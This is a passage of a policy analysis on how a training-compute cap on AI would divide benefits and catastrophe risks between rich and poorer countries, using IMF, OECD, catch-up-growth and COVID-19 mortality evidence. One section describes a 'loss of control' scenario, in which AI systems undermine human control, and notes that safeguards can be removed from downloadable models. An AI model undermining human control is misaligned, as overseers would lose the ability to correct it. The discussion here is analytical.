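### Languages, professionals and neglected diseases

Governments in lower-income countries name poor support for local languages among the main obstacles to using AI in public services. The World Bank reports that the latest general models are doing increasingly well in languages such as the thirteen official languages of Mali, with modest resources. This suggests that speakers of such languages benefit when someone else trains a stronger model. But SEA-LION, a set of models for South-East Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages.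 Neither finding isolates the effect of training compute, since newer models usually also have better data.

Scher and colleagues would allow an existing model 10^23 FLOP of further training, which leaves considerable room for language work. A model with 70 billion parameters could train on about 240 billion tokens within that limit, probably more than all the digitised text in most African languages. For these languages, the shortage of text is likely to limit training before the cap does.

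Stronger models might also do some of the work of professionals that poorer countries lack. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a later model. This is evidence that models have improved at medicine since GPT-4o, which the Kenyan clinics used, though HealthBench doesn't measure whether patients recover.

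This is weaker evidence that the improvement required a larger training run. o3 reasons at length before answering, and Epoch AI could not estimate its training compute. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developers can evidently make better models without making each training run larger, although these runs may still be far above 10^24 FLOP. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, many improvements could continue below it.

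In the Kenyan studies, a person decided whether to follow the model's advice, and much of the possible benefit was lost at that step. A model reliable enough to treat common illnesses by itself would avoid this problem and would do the most good where there is no clinician. This is the best reason to think that poorer countries need more capable models than they have now. The World Bank lists scarce skills as one of the obstacles, and a sufficiently capable model might remove it. But this is still a prediction. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Rethink Priorities expects that new diagnostic tools will still need trained workers, working supply chains and places to deliver treatment. Existing models stronger than GPT-4o could also provide some of the gain.

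Research on neglected diseases is different because patients can benefit from a model they never use. Someone without electricity can receive a vaccine that a laboratory in Boston developed with AI. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12 per cent of the world's disease burden but attract less than 1 per cent of research spending. AI could shorten the search for treatments by predicting the shapes of proteins and testing possible drugs on a computer. Farmers could benefit in the same way from crops bred with AI to withstand heat and drought.

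Much of this work uses specialised models rather than general ones, and Epoch AI found no biology models above 10^25 FLOP when it searched in mid-2025. Some may still lie above 10^24, but Scher and colleagues would let their technical body approve larger runs for medical technology. A cap would do more harm if the breakthroughs came from general models that can plan and carry out research themselves. Even then, a larger model would make research cheaper but would not make poor patients a more attractive market, and Rethink Priorities expects companies to aim AI at profitable diseases unless governments or donors pay them to do otherwise.

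### Sorting the benefits

AI's benefits to poorer countries fall into three groups: those that existing models already provide, those that developers could provide under the cap by adapting existing models or training small ones, and those that need larger training runs. Only the third group counts as a loss from an overly strict cap, and only if the larger models would have been safe. The table assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP that leaves existing models in service.

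| Benefit | Group | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and advice at the level of GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Already available | A ban on using existing models, or a supplier that withdraws them |
| Crop diagnosis on a phone, flood warnings | Already available | Little, since these models are small or specialised |
| Chatbots adapted to local languages and medical guidelines | Reachable by adaptation | A shortage of local text, or stricter limits on further training |
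| Cheap small models distilled from today's best | Reachable by adaptation | A rule that counts the teacher's compute |
| New general models about the size of GPT-4o mini | Mostly needs larger runs | More efficient algorithms |
| Medical care without a professional present | Probably needs larger runs | Better results than expected from existing models |
| General AI that conducts research on neglected diseases | Probably needs larger runs | An exemption for medical research |

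Today's AI already provides much of what governments in poorer countries use AI for. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, most of the AI that government offices buy makes predictions from data rather than generating text. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI forecasts of the monsoon helped farmers decide how much to plant and spend, and some saved as much as $560. The World Bank estimates that giving farmers monsoon forecasts is worth more than half as much as large irrigation schemes. AI weather models take a good deal of computing power to train but can run on a laptop, and farmers need only the forecast.

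Poorer countries might not receive a benefit classed as "needs larger runs" even without a cap. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, from November 2026, argues that many governments have too much debt for costly AI projects, though they can still help businesses adopt the technology. A better model also adds little to a clinic without electricity, so some of the apparent loss under a cap would have happened anyway. New medicines and seeds are less affected, because only the laboratory needs the model. The strongest case that a strict cap harms poorer countries may therefore rest on research in rich ones. That harm would be the hardest to see, because clinics would keep the tools they have and patients would not know which treatments the cap had prevented.

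## Would the lost growth fall mainly on rich or poor countries?

Rich countries would bear most of the loss in dollars, because they earn most of the world's income and economists expect AI to raise their incomes by a larger percentage. Poorer countries could still bear most of the loss in welfare, because they have several times as many people and losing a dollar hurts more when income is low. Economists have not forecast the loss from a cap, so any estimate of it has to be inferred from their forecasts of how much AI would add to growth.

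### The IMF's forecast

The most detailed forecast by income group comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, begin with productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital. They take a benchmark estimate of AI's effect in one country, Britain, and rescale it for each region:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × access × (region's exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark country's exposure × preparedness)

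Exposure, the share of jobs with many tasks that AI could affect, is about 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, and the low-income countries score between 0.33 and 0.40. Access equals 1 if a region can get the chips, data and software it needs. The IMF's model of the world economy then adds the effects of investment, trade and interest rates.

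Economists disagree widely about the benchmark, so Cerutti and colleagues run a low case, in which AI raises American productivity by 1.5 per cent over ten years, and a high case, in which the gain is 4.3 per cent. The table shows the resulting rise in each region's GDP after ten years.

| Region | Low case (%) | High case (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
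| Other advanced economies | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| China | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The IMF uses "low-income" more broadly than the World Bank does. Its group includes Bangladesh and Nigeria, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income.

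If a strict cap turned the high case into the low one, the last column would show each region's loss. Weighted by the regions' shares of world GDP, about 71 per cent of the lost output would fall on the advanced economies, 14 per cent on China and 15 per cent on the rest of the world, where most people live. This comparison is only a stand-in for a cap, since the two cases differ in assumed productivity and don't model training compute. But the formula multiplies every region's result by the benchmark gain, which suggests that anything that shrinks the benchmark gain would reduce each region's gain by roughly the same fraction, so the regions that stood to gain most would lose most.

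The rule fails if a cap also makes AI harder to get in some countries than in others. Cerutti and colleagues test this by halving access for low-income countries and for all emerging markets except China. GDP gains fall by about one percentage point in those countries and hardly change elsewhere. The American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Something similar could happen if governments stopped new training and then restricted foreigners' use of the powerful models that remained. Poorer countries would then lose from both the halt in training and the restrictions.

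The IMF's model leaves out foreign ownership of companies, so it misses the profits that AI firms would earn abroad for their shareholders at home. Including them would probably raise the rich countries' share of the loss further. The model also leaves out unemployment, which matters for the argument about export work below.

### Why the forecasts favour rich countries

*AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, a study for the OECD by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar ranking using mostly qualitative methods. It treats AI's effect on productivity as the product of three factors: how many firms and workers adopt it, how much of the economy's work it can do, and how much it helps with each task.

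The second factor alone makes the gain about 40 per cent smaller in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and about 25 per cent smaller in lower-middle-income countries, because fewer people there work in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services. Lower adoption widens the difference. A year of ChatGPT at $20 a month costs about a quarter of average annual income in low-income countries and a tenth in lower-middle-income ones, and these countries also have the problems with power, internet and schooling described in the previous section. Chaar and colleagues estimate that poorer countries' younger workforces, which take up AI faster, raise adoption by only 5 to 10 per cent. They find no clear difference between rich and poor countries in the third factor.

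AI use is much lower in many poor countries than in some rich ones. Anthropic (2025) reports that people in India use its Claude models 0.27 times as much as expected from the country's population, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times. *The Next Great Divergence*, by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), puts usage near 5 per cent in many low-income countries, against two people in three in some rich ones. UNDP also reports that nearly 70 per cent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, but that share is high because middle-income countries have large populations.

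UNDP does not divide its growth forecast by income group. Schellekens (2025), its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, says AI could add two percentage points or more to annual growth, with productivity gains of 3 to 5 per cent in finance and less than 1 per cent in agriculture. Two extra points a year compound to more than 20 per cent over a decade, about four times the IMF's high case for the United States. So the three institutions agree much more on who gains most than on the size of the gains. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the OECD study and UNDP both rely partly on the IMF's preparedness index.

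Chaar and colleagues cite other OECD work projecting that AI will add as little as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next ten years in countries short of skills and infrastructure, with a significant effect only later, because few firms there will have reorganised around it by then. If so, a cap that began today would reduce these countries' growth only slightly this decade, and most of their losses would come afterwards.

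### A model of late arrival

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has built a model whose results depend on this delay. In the model, machines take over nearly all work in the leading economies, a far more dramatic future than the one the IMF describes. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) presents the argument, and *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

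The model treats an economy as a long list of necessary tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output is

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (A × L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A their productivity. A great deal of one task cannot make up for the absence of another, so the tasks that still need people hold back the whole economy. As f rises, this bottleneck matters less and growth speeds up. Latham-Proença starts the leading economies at 2 per cent annual growth and has them reach 7.7 per cent when machines have taken over half of the work people now do, and 18 per cent when they have taken over all of it. The full transition, or takeoff, lasts 15 years.

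A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker, and that happens later where wages are low. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money for an employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the same robot would lose its owner $48,000 a year. Dear credit, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers make machines costlier still. Poorer countries therefore follow the same path as the leaders, but D years behind. D is the adoption lag, and

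D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years machine costs take to halve and R is how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the lag is about ten years.

Latham-Proença's central value for the lag is ten years, which has some historical support. In data on 25 technologies in 139 countries, the internet reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. The extra years allow for poorer countries using a technology less intensively even after it arrives.

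While everyone grows at a steady rate, a lag of ten years produces a constant ratio between incomes. Once growth accelerates, the same ten years produce a widening one, because the leaders are always further along the acceleration. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists: a 30-second lead covers more road once the leader starts downhill. If AI eventually adds B to annual growth, the lag leaves a poorer country's income lower than it would have been with immediate adoption by a factor of

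e^(B × D)

In the central case, B = 0.16 and D = 10, so the gap is e^1.6, or almost 5. It reaches this size in year 25, when the poorer countries finish their own takeoff, and then stays there.

The lag costs the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China roughly $1.25 quadrillion over those 25 years, discounted at 4 per cent a year. That is more than ten times the world's annual output. Coefficient Giving values shortening the lag by one year as highly as saving 115 million lives. Even with the lag, average income in these countries rises from about $4,200 to about $22,000 by year 25 with the central inputs, compared with about $108,000 if they had adopted AI without delay.

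These results depend on how much work AI automates. The 18 per cent figure comes from one published simulation of full automation, and Latham-Proença calls it a benchmark rather than a forecast. If machines take over only half of the remaining human work, the welfare loss from the lag falls by more than 60 per cent. The model also omits trade and capital flows, and it assumes that every country completes the transition. That assumption is probably too optimistic for poorer countries, many of which have not fully adopted electricity.

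### What happens if a cap delays the leaders

The model estimates the cost of the lag between countries, which would exist with or without a cap. The table uses the model's central inputs to show how much a cap would lower income if it postponed the takeoff by five years everywhere and changed nothing else. Year 0 is when the takeoff would have begun without the cap.

| Year | Income loss in leading economies | Income loss in poorer countries |
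|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0% |
| 15 | 49% | 4% |
| 20 | 55% | 26% |
| 25 | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 55% | 55% |

Both groups eventually lose the same percentage, but the poorer countries lose it ten years later. They lose nothing in the first ten years because AI would not yet have changed their economies even without the cap. The cap also delays the gap between the groups. By year 15, the lag alone would have put the leaders ahead by a factor of about 2.7 without the cap, and by only 1.4 with it. A poorer country's government might welcome the smaller gap if it cares about relative position, but would not if it cares about its citizens' absolute income.

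Supporters of a cap most fear systems that can run an economy without people, so a good part of these huge losses may result from a cap that was right rather than one that was too strict.

A real cap would probably change the lag as well. If it slowed the fall in machine costs instead of postponing it, so that costs halved every four and a half years rather than every three, the lag given by the formula would grow from ten years to fifteen, and the final income gap from fivefold to elevenfold. But a delay also gives poorer countries time to extend their power grids and train engineers. If they used it to reduce their cost disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, the lag would shrink to seven years and the final gap to about threefold. Whether a cap widens or narrows the gap therefore depends partly on what governments and donors do while it is in force.

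### Counting the loss in dollars and in welfare

A hypothetical example shows how much the answer depends on the unit used to measure the loss. It assumes that 1.2 billion people in rich countries earn $60,000 a year each, and that 5.4 billion people in poorer countries, again excluding China, earn $4,200. It also assumes that a strict cap costs the first group 2 per cent of income and the second group 1 per cent. This two-to-one ratio matches the IMF's results for the United States and low-income countries. It may slightly understate the poorer group's loss, because most of that group lives in emerging markets such as India, where the IMF expects somewhat larger gains than in low-income countries.

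About 86 per cent of the dollar loss falls on the rich group, which loses $1.44 trillion, or $1,200 per person. The poor group loses $227 billion, or $42 per person.

Economists often measure welfare by the logarithm of income. On this measure, losing 1 per cent of income harms everyone equally, so a dollar matters about 14 times as much to someone on $4,200 as to someone on $60,000. Each rich person suffers twice the harm of each poor person, but there are four and a half times as many poor people, so the poor bear about 69 per cent of the welfare loss.

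If the poor group's loss comes ten years later, as the catch-up model suggests, discounting it at 4 per cent a year reduces its weight by about a third.

| Measure | Share of loss on rich group | Share of loss on poor group |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 86% | 14% |
| Welfare (logarithm of income) | 31% | 69% |
| Welfare, with the poor group's loss ten years later | 40% | 60% |

The third row is open to challenge because it discounts welfare, which treats a person's hardship as less important if it happens later. Discounting money is common, since people can invest it. Latham-Proença discounts dollars at 4 per cent and welfare at zero, which would leave the poor group's share at 69 per cent. None of these figures includes extra moral weight for being worse off, a question for a later section.

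The finding that the poor group bears most of the welfare loss is fairly robust. With no discounting, the poor group would bear less than half only if its loss fell below about 0.45 per cent of income, less than a quarter of the rich group's percentage loss. That could happen if AI did very little for poorer countries.

### Could poorer countries gain the most?

Some economists think AI could help people in poorer countries most because expertise is scarcest there. Chaar and colleagues mention, without testing it, the possibility that AI could let less qualified workers do jobs that used to require experts, which would increase what countries can produce, especially where experts are few. Coefficient Giving considers a similar case, in which a Nigerian chemical plant cannot find enough chemical engineers and uses an AI model to fill the gap.

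The evidence on individual workers is mixed. Studies of taxi drivers, call-centre staff and programmers often find that AI helps the least skilled most, but they cover people who already had the job. In a representative sample of British workers, highly educated people gained about as much as others, because they tend to work in occupations where AI is more useful. Chaar and colleagues conclude that AI is better at narrowing differences within an occupation than at helping people move up to another. For example, AI may make a Kenyan clinical officer better at the job without enabling them to become a surgeon.

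Optimists also point to leapfrogging, in which a country skips an older technology. Cerutti and colleagues cite M-Pesa, which brought financial services to Kenyans who had never had a bank account, and think cheap, openly available models such as DeepSeek's could allow similar leapfrogging with AI. Mobile phones spread among firms without landlines in developing countries, but advanced automation did not spread in the same way, because it needs computers, internet access and changes to how a firm works. AI for business seems closer to automation, while a chatbot that answers questions over an ordinary phone call is closer to M-Pesa.

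The two sides partly measure different things. The forecasts that predict larger gains for rich countries are forecasts of GDP. A correct diagnosis for a child in rural Malawi may add almost nothing to that country's GDP for twenty years, yet it could matter more to the family than any gain in office productivity would to a household in Boston. If benefits of this kind are large and need models above the cap, the growth forecasts understate what poorer countries would lose. However, there is little evidence that they need such models (see the previous section).

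### Export work

The answer may depend most on what AI does to the jobs that poorer countries do for richer ones. Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by exporting goods made with cheap labour. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI threatens this path, as well as the newer one through call centres and IT services that India and the Philippines rely on. It cites estimates that automation could eliminate as many as 60 per cent of garment jobs in Bangladesh by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies in rich countries may find it cheaper to automate work at home than to send it abroad, but that the effect on labour markets in developing countries remains unclear.

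Trade could also help poorer countries by making the software and medicines they import cheaper. But Chaar and colleagues report that a country which adopts little AI would gain little overall, because its exports would become less competitive. Coefficient Giving expects stronger demand for minerals and tourism, but doubts that this will be enough. Much depends on how soon robots can do physical work. If AI can do office work long before then, poorer countries can specialise in manufacturing and other physical work for export, and Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument would then be much less important.

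Where AI would destroy export jobs, a strict cap would delay that harm as well as AI's benefits. The effect would differ greatly between countries. The Philippines could gain a lot from the delay because it has a large outsourcing industry, but it could also lose a lot because its workers use AI more, relative to national income, than people in many rich countries do. A country that exports mainly crops has few jobs of this kind to protect.

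In the illustration, the poor group's 1 per cent loss from the cap could be a 2 per cent benefit from AI minus a 1 per cent loss from export work that AI would displace. If AI displaced no export work, the cap would cost the group the full 2 per cent, and its share of the welfare loss would rise from 69 to 82 per cent. If the damage to exports were twice as large, it would cancel the benefit, and the cap would cost the poor group nothing on average. The rich group would bear at least three-quarters of the dollar loss in all three cases.

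## Is the risk of an AI catastrophe shared equally across countries?

Human extinction would kill everyone in every country. Most other disasters people fear from AI would harm some countries more than others, and the experience of COVID-19 suggests that poorer countries would usually fare worse. How unequally a cap that is too loose would harm countries therefore depends on which disaster it allows.

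### Extinction and loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find even extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

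If regaining control were impossible, neither wealth nor good government would protect a country for long. But the definition also covers events that people could reverse at great expense, for example by shutting down and rebuilding a large part of a country's computer networks. A rich country could pay for that more easily than a poor one.

Even extinction would not affect all countries equally if the loss is measured in years of life, which health statisticians count as well as deaths. In a standard table cited in Madden (2026), *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, someone who dies at 20 loses about 69 years and someone who dies at 80 loses about 13. Poorer countries have younger populations, so they would lose more years per person.

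### What happened in the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 provides the best measurements of how one shock harmed different countries. Because many countries tested few people, researchers estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would have expected in normal times. A World Health Organization (WHO) study, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments reported. More than half of the excess deaths were in lower-middle-income countries.

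Comparing COVID-19 death rates across whole populations makes poorer countries look better off than they were, because the disease mainly killed old people and poorer countries have younger populations. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) used only age, sex and existing illnesses to predict that 0.11 per cent of infected people would die in western sub-Saharan Africa, against 1.07 per cent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They called the predictions for poorer countries lower bounds, because the underlying death rates came from places with advanced health systems.

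*COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) removes much of the age difference by covering only people aged 60 and over. The table gives its figures for deaths in 2020 and 2021, and for the share of older adults in the median country who had completed a first course of vaccine by the end of 2022.

| Income group | Deaths reported by age, 60 and over | Estimated excess deaths, 60 and over | Excess deaths per 100,000 a year | Older adults vaccinated |
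|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,077,394 | 1.8 million | 308 | 90% |
| Upper-middle | 757,692 | 3.6 million | 423 | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 145,689 | 6.3 million | 1,039 | 73% |
| Low | 859 | 0.5 million | 752 | 33% |

An older person in a lower-middle-income country was more than three times as likely to die as one in a high-income country. These figures imply that if older people in all the poorer countries had died at the high-income rate, there would have been about 4.7 million excess deaths among them instead of 10.4 million. The gap looks much smaller without the adjustment for age. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a pooled analysis of 79 countries, found 133 excess deaths per 100,000 people of all ages in lower-middle-income countries and 76 in high-income ones, though the margins of error overlap.

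Madden adjusts for age more fully by calculating what each country's excess mortality would have been if all had the same age structure. Across 32 countries, this adjusted excess mortality tended to be lower where income per head was higher (a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). It had no clear relation to income inequality within countries. The sample includes only countries with good records, so it provides little evidence about the poorest.

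Income was far from the only influence. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* estimates that the region covering central and eastern Europe and central Asia had the most excess deaths, at 270 per 100,000 people, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean with 199. High-income countries had 90, and East and South-East Asia and Oceania together had 24. Mongolia, which is not a rich country, had fewer deaths than normal over the two years. A government that keeps an infection out can protect its people even if its hospitals are weak.

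The figures for the poorest countries are also the least certain. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly death records for only six of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region and had to estimate the rest with a statistical model. India strongly affects the lower-middle-income figure, and its estimated 4.74 million excess deaths have a plausible range of 3.31 to 6.45 million.

States might tighten an overly loose compute cap after an accident, but only if they noticed the harm, and poor records could hide it. In data broken down by age, low-income countries reported 859 COVID-19 deaths among people over 60, about one for every 600 that the WHO estimates. An AI-related disaster that killed mainly people in such countries could look minor for a long time to the governments that set the cap.

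### Who got the vaccine, and when

Regulators authorised the first effective Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020. According to Wong and colleagues, there was not enough vaccine for every country until late 2021. About 70 per cent of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 fell in 2021, when vaccines existed but were in short supply. Msemburi and colleagues write that infections rose faster than vaccination in many populous countries that the virus had largely spared until then. In the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, deaths in the middle of 2021 were more than double the normal number.

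These deaths cannot all be attributed to late vaccines. Wong and colleagues did not test how vaccination affected mortality, and new variants and the early lifting of restrictions may have contributed. Supply was also not the only obstacle to vaccination. A year after supply became sufficient, the median low-income country had vaccinated only a third of its older adults. Wong and colleagues attribute the slower progress in poorer countries to both limited access and limited capacity to deliver the doses.

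### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would probably repeat much of this pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still unclear how much AI raises this danger. If such an attack happened, survival would again depend on hospitals and on how quickly governments could deliver vaccines.

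The age pattern might not hold for another disease. Young populations gave poorer countries a large advantage against COVID-19, but only because it rarely killed the young. If a disease killed people of all ages alike, the gap between rich and poor countries across all ages would be closer to the gap among the over-60s. Such a disease could also kill far more people than COVID-19 did. Msemburi and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 1 per cent of the world's population, which would be 75 million people today.

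Some defences protect everyone. If the companies that make DNA to order screen out dangerous sequences, people in countries without such companies are safer too. But a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics mainly protects the country that can afford it.

Language could add to the inequality, because health workers may rely on AI to translate advice in an emergency. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty scientists, gives examples from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

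### Cyberattacks and financial collapse

The United Nations panel concludes that the global South is disproportionately exposed to security risks from AI because it relies on foreign software, has limited capacity to withstand and repair damage, and is short of local data, which makes AI systems work less well there. Safeguards are also weaker in languages with little digital text, where models produce unsafe answers more readily. The panel offers no measure of the difference comparable to the COVID-19 figures, so its conclusion is expert judgement. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, writing that risks "may manifest differently across countries and regions" because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary, which leaves open who would fare worse.

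Countries that depend less on computers could suffer less from a cyberattack, though this is more plausible for the first days of an attack than afterwards. A clinic that keeps its records on paper cannot lose them to hackers, and a village without electricity does not lose power when the grid fails. But the same clinic may get its medicines through a port, a bank and a foreign supplier that all run on software. And where a country has few digital systems, many people may depend on the same one, as Kenyans do on mobile money.

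Repairs to software flaws might reach poorer countries late, as vaccines did. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using new AI models to find flaws in widely used software. Within weeks the models had found many, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The developers gave only selected organisations access to the models, because attackers could also use them to find flaws. Others had to wait for the repairs. A repair is easier to share than a vaccine because copying it takes almost no effort, but someone still has to install it, and an organisation with no technical staff may not do so for months.

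The evidence on an AI-caused financial collapse is even thinner. Heavily indebted governments would struggle to borrow enough to rescue banks or support families, and poor households have few savings. But a country whose banks do little business abroad might escape the first losses and feel the crisis mainly through lower exports and less money from relatives overseas. The risk probably varies more among poorer countries than between rich and poor ones.

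### Exposed without a say

People equally at risk from AI may have contributed very unequally to that risk. According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The leading developers hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

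Bengio and colleagues point out that developers bear only part of the harm that their risks could cause. Suppose a company expects to bear 1 per cent of the harm from a disaster. If it considers only its own gains and losses, it will accept a risk a hundred times as large as it would if it bore all the harm. Extinction would kill the company's owners too, but the company's calculation would still leave out the deaths of eight billion other people.

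Most of those people's governments have little influence. The panel cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up, which limits their influence.

Attackers share responsibility with developers. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so an attacker could be in any country, but the attacker would still depend on someone having trained and released the model.

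### What an overly loose cap would cost poorer countries

The two groups from the previous section, 1.2 billion people on $60,000 a year and 5.4 billion on $4,200, can also illustrate how the risk from an overly loose cap is divided. Suppose such a cap adds five percentage points to the chance of a pandemic that kills 300 people per 100,000 in the rich group and 1,000 per 100,000 in the poor group, roughly the ratio for older people in the COVID-19 figures. It may also add a small chance of extinction. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

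| Added risk | Expected deaths per 100,000, rich group | Expected deaths per 100,000, poor group | Poor group's share of deaths | Poor group's share of lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic only | 15 | 50 | 94% | 51% |
| Pandemic and 0.01% chance of extinction | 25 | 60 | 92% | 43% |
| Pandemic and 0.1% chance of extinction | 115 | 150 | 85% | 29% |
| 0.1% chance of extinction only | 100 | 100 | 82% | 24% |

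The last column counts each death as the loss of that person's yearly income. The more someone worries about extinction relative to lesser disasters, the more equal the danger per person looks across countries. Even if the danger is the same for everyone, most of the dead would be in poorer countries, because most people live there.

In the earlier example, the poor group bore 14 per cent of the cost of an overly strict cap in dollars and 69 per cent in welfare. It bears a larger share of the cost of an overly loose cap by both measures, with 24 to 51 per cent of the lost income and, if every life counts equally, 82 to 94 per cent of the loss of life. Its share is larger because under the strict cap it loses half the percentage of income that the rich group loses, whereas a catastrophe of the kinds in the table would kill at least as large a percentage of its people as of the rich group's.

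These shares do not show which mistake would harm poorer countries more in total, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk people would accept for the benefits of AI. The next section covers both. The comparison of shares would also reverse for some disasters. For example, a cyberattack might do proportionally less damage in poorer countries because they use fewer computers. If the proportional damage there were less than half that in richer countries, poorer countries would bear a smaller share of the loss from the attack than from the strict cap.

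## Would people in poorer countries rationally accept more risk?

On standard economic assumptions, people in poorer countries would rationally accept more risk if they could expect a reasonable share of the gains. People with low incomes benefit more from a given rise in living standards, so they have reason to accept a higher chance of catastrophe to get it. But a country that expects almost none of the gains would be taking the same risk for very little benefit. Poverty therefore raises the break-even risk and exclusion from the gains lowers it, where the break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which a person or country is indifferent between going ahead and holding back.

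### Why richer people spend more on safety

Americans spent 5.2 per cent of their total resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4 per cent in 2000. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that growing richer could justify this increase. In their basic model, lifetime wellbeing is the number of years a person expects to live multiplied by the wellbeing from each year's consumption. A third car adds less wellbeing to a year than the first, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of wellbeing. So as people grow richer, it makes sense for them to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive.

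How strong this effect is depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Hall and Jones write the wellbeing from consuming c in a year as

u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Death counts as zero, and the constant b makes life better than death. A higher γ (gamma) means that extra consumption loses its value faster. At γ = 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. When γ is above 1, a year's wellbeing can approach b but never exceed it, however rich the person becomes.

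Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, who consumes about $40,000, so v is about 6. If γ is at least 1, v rises with income, and richer people will give up a larger fraction of their income for safety.

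At γ = 1, v is about 3.75 for someone who consumes $4,200 a year, roughly the average income in poorer countries outside China. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that an American would pay $100,000, or two and a half years' consumption, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. The same method gives about $6,300, or a year and a half of consumption, for the person on $4,200 with forty years left to live. That person would accept more risk than the American but would still give up a lot to avoid it.

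### How much risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, using AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year, and each year of use carries a probability δ (delta) of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

because beyond that point another year's growth is worth less than the lives it puts at risk. Jones sets g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, so Americans should stop once v has risen from 6 to 10. At γ = 1, v rises so slowly that they would continue for 40 years, until consumption had grown 55-fold, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way. At γ = 2 they would stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction, and at γ = 3 they would accept only 2 per cent. If δ were 2 per cent, they should never start, because v is already above 5.

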